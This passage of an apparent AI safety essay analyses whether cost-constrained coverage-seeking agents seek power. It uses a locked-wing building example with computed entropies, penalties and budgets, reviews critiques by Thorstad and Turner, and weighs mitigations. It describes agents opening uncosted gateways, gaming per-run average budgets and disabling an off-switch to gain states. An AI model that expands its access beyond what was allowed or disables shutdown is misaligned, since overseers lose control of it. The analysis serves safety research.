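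In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that such results do not show that artificial agents would disempower humanity. An agent may value its options without valuing them enough to cause a catastrophe, and it can be well placed to achieve its goals without controlling other people. He also doubts that much can be learned about a particular agent from rearrangements of its goals, since it pursues only the goals it has. He compares the agent to a person who would find money useful but does not rob a bank, because they also care about other people and the law.

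His Dreamland example challenges the theorem's reliance on counting states. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, such as different ways of counting sheep. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour entering it. Either adding such a network is an easy fix for designers, or the agent would regard all these states as much the same, in which case counting states is a poor guide to whether it resists shutdown.

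Turner now puts little weight on the original theorems. In 2023 he added a note to his blog post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, calling it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He objects that it gives an unrealistic picture of the role reward functions play in training.

*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) argues for the opposite position on different grounds. It claims that an agent that values control over its future also prefers regions with many possible actions for their own sake, so it can seek power without needing it for another goal. The paper raises the same concern about an AI scientist motivated only by curiosity, and calls for safe exploration methods or alignment constraints.

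Part of this dispute does not apply to a coverage-seeking agent. The designer wrote down its objective, so nobody has to guess its goal or average over possible goals. Thorstad's comparison with the bank robber also applies differently, because the costs in the agent's constraint take the place of scruples, and they cover only what the designer listed.

### The agent's own reason to open new regions

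Opening the wing always raises the highest entropy a coverage-seeking agent can achieve. Every distribution it could reach before is still available, and the new optimum must include the wing, because an agent with the exact entropy objective visits every state within reach. By contrast, an agent with a random goal gains nothing from the wing in a quarter of cases.

Power and entropy also grow differently as rooms are added. For an agent with random rewards between 0 and 1, going from 4 rooms to 16 raises average power by 0.141, and no number of added rooms can raise it by more than 0.2 from its level at 4 rooms. Entropy rises by the logarithm of the ratio of room counts, which is ln 4 = 1.386 for each fourfold increase, as long as the runs are long enough to use the new rooms.

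The gain from opening a lock is large enough to justify serious risks, even for an agent with a heavy penalty on failure. Suppose the lock may malfunction and trap the agent in place for the rest of a 160-step run. A single-run agent that tries the lock on its first move does better on average than one that never tries it, as long as the chance of being trapped is below one half. If the agent covers the plain rooms first and tries the lock after 40 steps, this threshold rises to about two thirds.

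The maximum occupancy principle of Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues gives a similar result. Their agents prefer a room with more available actions to one with fewer, and in the food-source test the agents stored enough energy to reach the other rooms. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues present this as ordinary goal-directed behaviour, but it is also a simple form of acquiring resources. An agent in the locked building that maximises only action entropy, with γ = 0.99, would have about a 74% chance of unlocking the wing at each step.

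### The locked wing under a budget

Suppose first that the building has both the hot room and the wing, and that only the hot room has a cost. With a budget of zero hot steps, the agent stays out of the hot room but still unlocks the wing, as it would without the limit, and its entropy rises from 1.386 to 2.773.

In fact, a stricter limit on the hazard makes the wing more attractive:

| Budget for the hot room | Entropy with the wing locked | Entropy with the wing open | Gain from unlocking |
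|---|---|---|---|
| None (no limit) | 1.609 | 2.833 | 1.224 |
| 5 steps in 100 | 1.515 | 2.832 | 1.317 |
| 0 | 1.386 | 2.773 | 1.386 |

The agent replaces the coverage it loses in the hot room with coverage elsewhere. Opening the wing also makes the hazard limit easier to meet. Under the 5-step budget, the multiplier on heat falls from 1.56 to 0.17 once the wing is open, because an agent with 17 rooms would spend only 5.9 steps in the hot room even without a limit. A designer who watches only the heat would therefore see an improvement.

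Now suppose the designer notices the lock and charges 1 for opening it, with an average budget of 0.05 per run. Under the pooled objective, the agent unlocks the wing in one run out of 20 and spends that whole run there. The wing then receives 5% of all visits, and the pooled entropy is

0.05 · ln(12/0.05) + 0.95 · ln(4/0.95) = 1.640

A cost of 1 for each step in the wing, with a budget of 5 steps, allows the same distribution and entropy. But as with the pit, a per-step cost would let the agent open the wing briefly in every run.

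The single-run agent also unlocks the wing in one run out of 20 under the budget of 0.05, but it divides its time in that run evenly among all 16 rooms. Its average entropy rises only from 1.386 to 1.456.

These figures assume that the lock closes between runs, as it would when a simulator resets. In a real building, the wing might stay open. If so, the agent has a 5% chance of opening it in each run until it succeeds, and the probability that the wing is open is 64% after 20 runs and over 99% after 100. Every run meets the budget, and the agent incurs no further cost after the first opening. Limiting the average cost per run is therefore a poor way to limit a gain that carries over between runs.

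### The price that deters unlocking

A designer might instead set a fixed penalty β, in nats, for opening the lock. A single-run agent gains 1.386 nats by opening it, so any larger penalty keeps it out. The penalty needed grows slowly with the size of the wing, reaching ln 250 = 5.52 nats for a wing of 996 rooms if the run is long enough to visit them.

Run length also limits the gain. An agent cannot visit more rooms than it has steps, so in a run of 160 steps its entropy is at most ln 160 = 5.08. A penalty above 5.08 − 1.39 = 3.69 therefore deters the single-run agent however large the wing is. The designer needs to know only the length of the run to set this penalty. This helps because the designer may not know what lies behind a door.

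A single penalty can deter the agent from opening several doors, though not in every layout. If the building has a row of wings with 12 rooms each, the first wing adds 1.386 nats of entropy, the second 0.560 and the third 0.357, so a penalty that deters the agent from entering the first also deters it from entering the rest. If each door instead leads to a region that quadruples the total number of rooms, each adds 1.386 nats until the run is too short for the agent to use the extra space.

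As with the one-way door, no finite price fully deters the pooled agent. If it unlocks the wing in a share q of its runs and stays there for the whole of each, its best choice satisfies

q = 3 / (3 + e^β)

The 3 is the ratio of wing rooms to plain rooms. At a penalty of 1.386, which stops the single-run agent, the pooled agent still unlocks the wing in 43% of its runs. A penalty of 4.04 reduces this to 5%, matching the budget of 0.05, and a penalty of 10 reduces it to about one run in 7,300. The penalty would have to be 10.95 to hold the rate at 5% for a wing of 12,000 rooms.

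### What cost limits leave out

One argument against relying on cost limits is that they apply only where a designer has assigned a cost, and gains in control often harm nobody at the moment they happen. The budget for the hot room, for example, did not cover the lock. An off-switch may have no cost attached either. If the state records whether the switch works, the switch doubles the number of states, as the vase did, and the agent gains coverage by keeping it disabled for half of the run. The agent does not have to foresee a shutdown or care about one, because disabling the switch gives it more states to visit.

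Existing tests do not cover gains in an agent's power, because their designers assign costs to touching hazards or leaving a permitted area. An agent could score perfectly on all of them and still open every door that has no cost. Yang and Spaan's convergence argument for CEM also assumes that costs depend on the agent's state, not its action, so it covers a cost for each step inside a locked wing but not a cost for unlocking it.

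The pooled agent uses any positive budget that would add coverage. A designer may be able to tolerate a budget of 5 steps in the hot room, but no positive budget for unlocking if one success is enough to do the damage.

A cost limit does not by itself stop an agent from expanding into new regions. This does not mean that an agent confined to simulated rooms would be dangerous, or that every newly opened room gives it more power over people. If the new wing is an empty storeroom, the operator may want the agent to have access to it. Expansion becomes a serious concern when the new regions contain things other people rely on and the designer has not recognised the gateways to them.

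### Closing the gateways

The most direct solution is to give gateway actions a budget of zero or, better, to remove them from the agent's options. The agent in the locked building then never opens the wing. This also works for the pooled agent, and it takes one rule instead of 12 costs on the rooms behind the door.

A cost limit can keep the agent out of the wing only if the designer lists every way in. If there are 20 ways in and the designer independently identifies each with a probability of 95%, the chance of finding all of them is 36%. If the designer misses even one, a coverage-seeking agent that knows about it will use it. A rule that permits only listed actions is safer than one that forbids listed actions, but it also keeps the agent out of any harmless region that the designer did not think of.

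A designer can limit the number of rooms the agent can enter in one step instead of listing gateways. This number depends only on the state, 4 with the lock closed and 16 with it open, so the designer can treat it as a cost. The limit must hold in every run. If it applies only to the average over runs and steps, a limit of 4.6 rooms again lets the agent keep the wing open in one run out of 20.

Limiting the formal measure of power would not achieve the same result, because that measure hardly changes when the agent unlocks a door it could have unlocked anyway. Counting rooms within one step captures only immediate gains, so a key on a table does not increase the count until the agent uses it. The designer would also need a model of the environment to compute the count.

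The limit reduces the coverage the agent can achieve. If the agent can reach k rooms and never changes which rooms are in reach, a single run's entropy cannot exceed ln k, so holding it to 4 rooms instead of 16 halves its maximum entropy. If the operator wants the agent to collect data for unknown later tasks, some of those tasks may need the wing. A designer can open the wing and let the agent explore it, so that a person still makes the decision.

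### Coverage without control

Another reply is that coverage seeking may not be a search for power. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) distinguishes entropy objectives, which reward an agent for visiting rarely seen states, from empowerment, which measures how strongly its actions determine what happens next. Formally, empowerment is the largest possible mutual information between actions and future states. In a deterministic building, it is the logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can choose between.

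With the lock closed, the agent can move to any of four rooms or open the lock in one step, so its one-step empowerment is ln 5 = 1.609. With the lock open and no way to close it, the agent can reach any of 16 rooms, and its empowerment is ln 16 = 2.773. Both an empowerment-seeking agent and a coverage-seeking agent open the wing. Afterwards, the empowerment-seeking agent can stay in any room, since all have the same empowerment, while the coverage-seeking agent spreads its time over all 16 and has no reason to guard the door or keep anyone else out.

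A coverage-seeking agent will leave a state again if it can, which counts against describing it as hoarding control. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because an agent that wants to visit every state also has a reason to keep access to them, and its reason for opening a lock is as strong as that of an agent that seeks control. Whether its visits are harmless depends on what it does during them. In a building where the state records who holds the keys, visiting all states evenly includes visiting those in which the agent holds them.

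In Kiefer's terms, an agent that seeks only coverage lacks the constraint that makes an empowerment-seeking agent value control. It would visit regions where its actions have random effects, which an empowerment-seeking agent would avoid.

### Changing the objective

The designer can also reduce the reward for opening new regions. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues show that their agent's attraction to rooms with many actions disappears if it measures the randomness of its actions relative to a default policy. If the default is uniform, the return at each step becomes

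H(A | s) − ln |A(s)|

where |A(s)| is the number of actions available. An agent that acts at random then scores zero everywhere, with 4 choices or with 16. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues regard this as a defect, since they want their agents to value having more options. For a designer who fears expansion, it is an advantage.

Removing the agent's attraction to unlocking the wing does not make it avoid unlocking. In the locked building, such an agent treats unlocking as one of five equally good actions and takes it with probability 1/5 at each step, so after 20 steps the wing is open in 99% of runs. Keeping the agent out still requires a cost or a closed gateway, but even a small cost would now have a strong effect because the agent gains nothing by unlocking the wing.

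Thorstad's Dreamland suggests another change, such as adding a harmless simulated maze of 1,000 rooms that the agent can enter and leave at will. In a run of 160 steps, the agent could then visit a new room at every step without touching the lock. This would already give it the maximum entropy of 5.08, so unlocking the wing would add nothing. Coverage-seeking agents may be the clearest case in which Thorstad's example works, because their objective counts distinct states even if those states are substantially alike.

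The pooled agent still enters the wing, spending 12 of every 1,016 steps there if unlocking carries no penalty. With a penalty of 4.04 for unlocking, it opens the wing in about one run out of 4,800, compared with one in 20 without the maze. Adding a maze is therefore an easy way to make other limits work better. However, the agent then learns mostly about the maze, which defeats the purpose of exploring the building. The designer also has to control how the agent represents its states. If a learned representation gave all the rooms of the maze similar features, the agent would no longer treat them as 1,000 different places.

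### Experiments that come close

No published experiment appears to measure how much control coverage-seeking agents gain under a cost limit. Two 2025 studies measure related quantities but do not test cost limits.

*Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (2025) compared adults, children and reinforcement-learning agents in an open-world game. It measured the entropy of each player's visits over all episodes, along with information gain and empowerment. Adults scored highest on almost every measure. NovelD, an agent with a novelty bonus, and an agent that learned from the game's reward had similar entropy and empowerment, and both had more empowerment than the children. APT, the agent closest to a state-entropy objective, scored worse than the other learning agents on every measure, including entropy.

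NovelD and the reward-trained agent scored similarly, which fits the idea that getting around a world and gaining influence over it often go together. But the comparison includes too few agents to separate the effect of the objective from the quality of the algorithm. APT's result shows that training an agent for coverage does not guarantee much coverage in a complex environment, let alone much control.

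*From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) compared agents that sought novelty, information or empowerment, and counted their discoveries and deaths. The agent driven by empowerment alone explored poorly. The version that learned a model of its world never got through a bottleneck into the rest of the environment, while agents with the other motivations did. This supports the view that seeking control and seeking coverage can produce different behaviour. It also gives a reason to worry about coverage in particular, since the agents looking for something new were the ones that got through.

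An experiment testing whether a cost limit stops an agent from expanding its power would need an environment with at least one gateway that carries no cost. It would need to record what the agent can reach at the end of each run as well as the costs it incurred. Safety Gym and the grid worlds used so far record only the costs. The most important feature would be a gateway that stays open between runs, because a limit on the average cost per run allows the largest lasting gains when it does.
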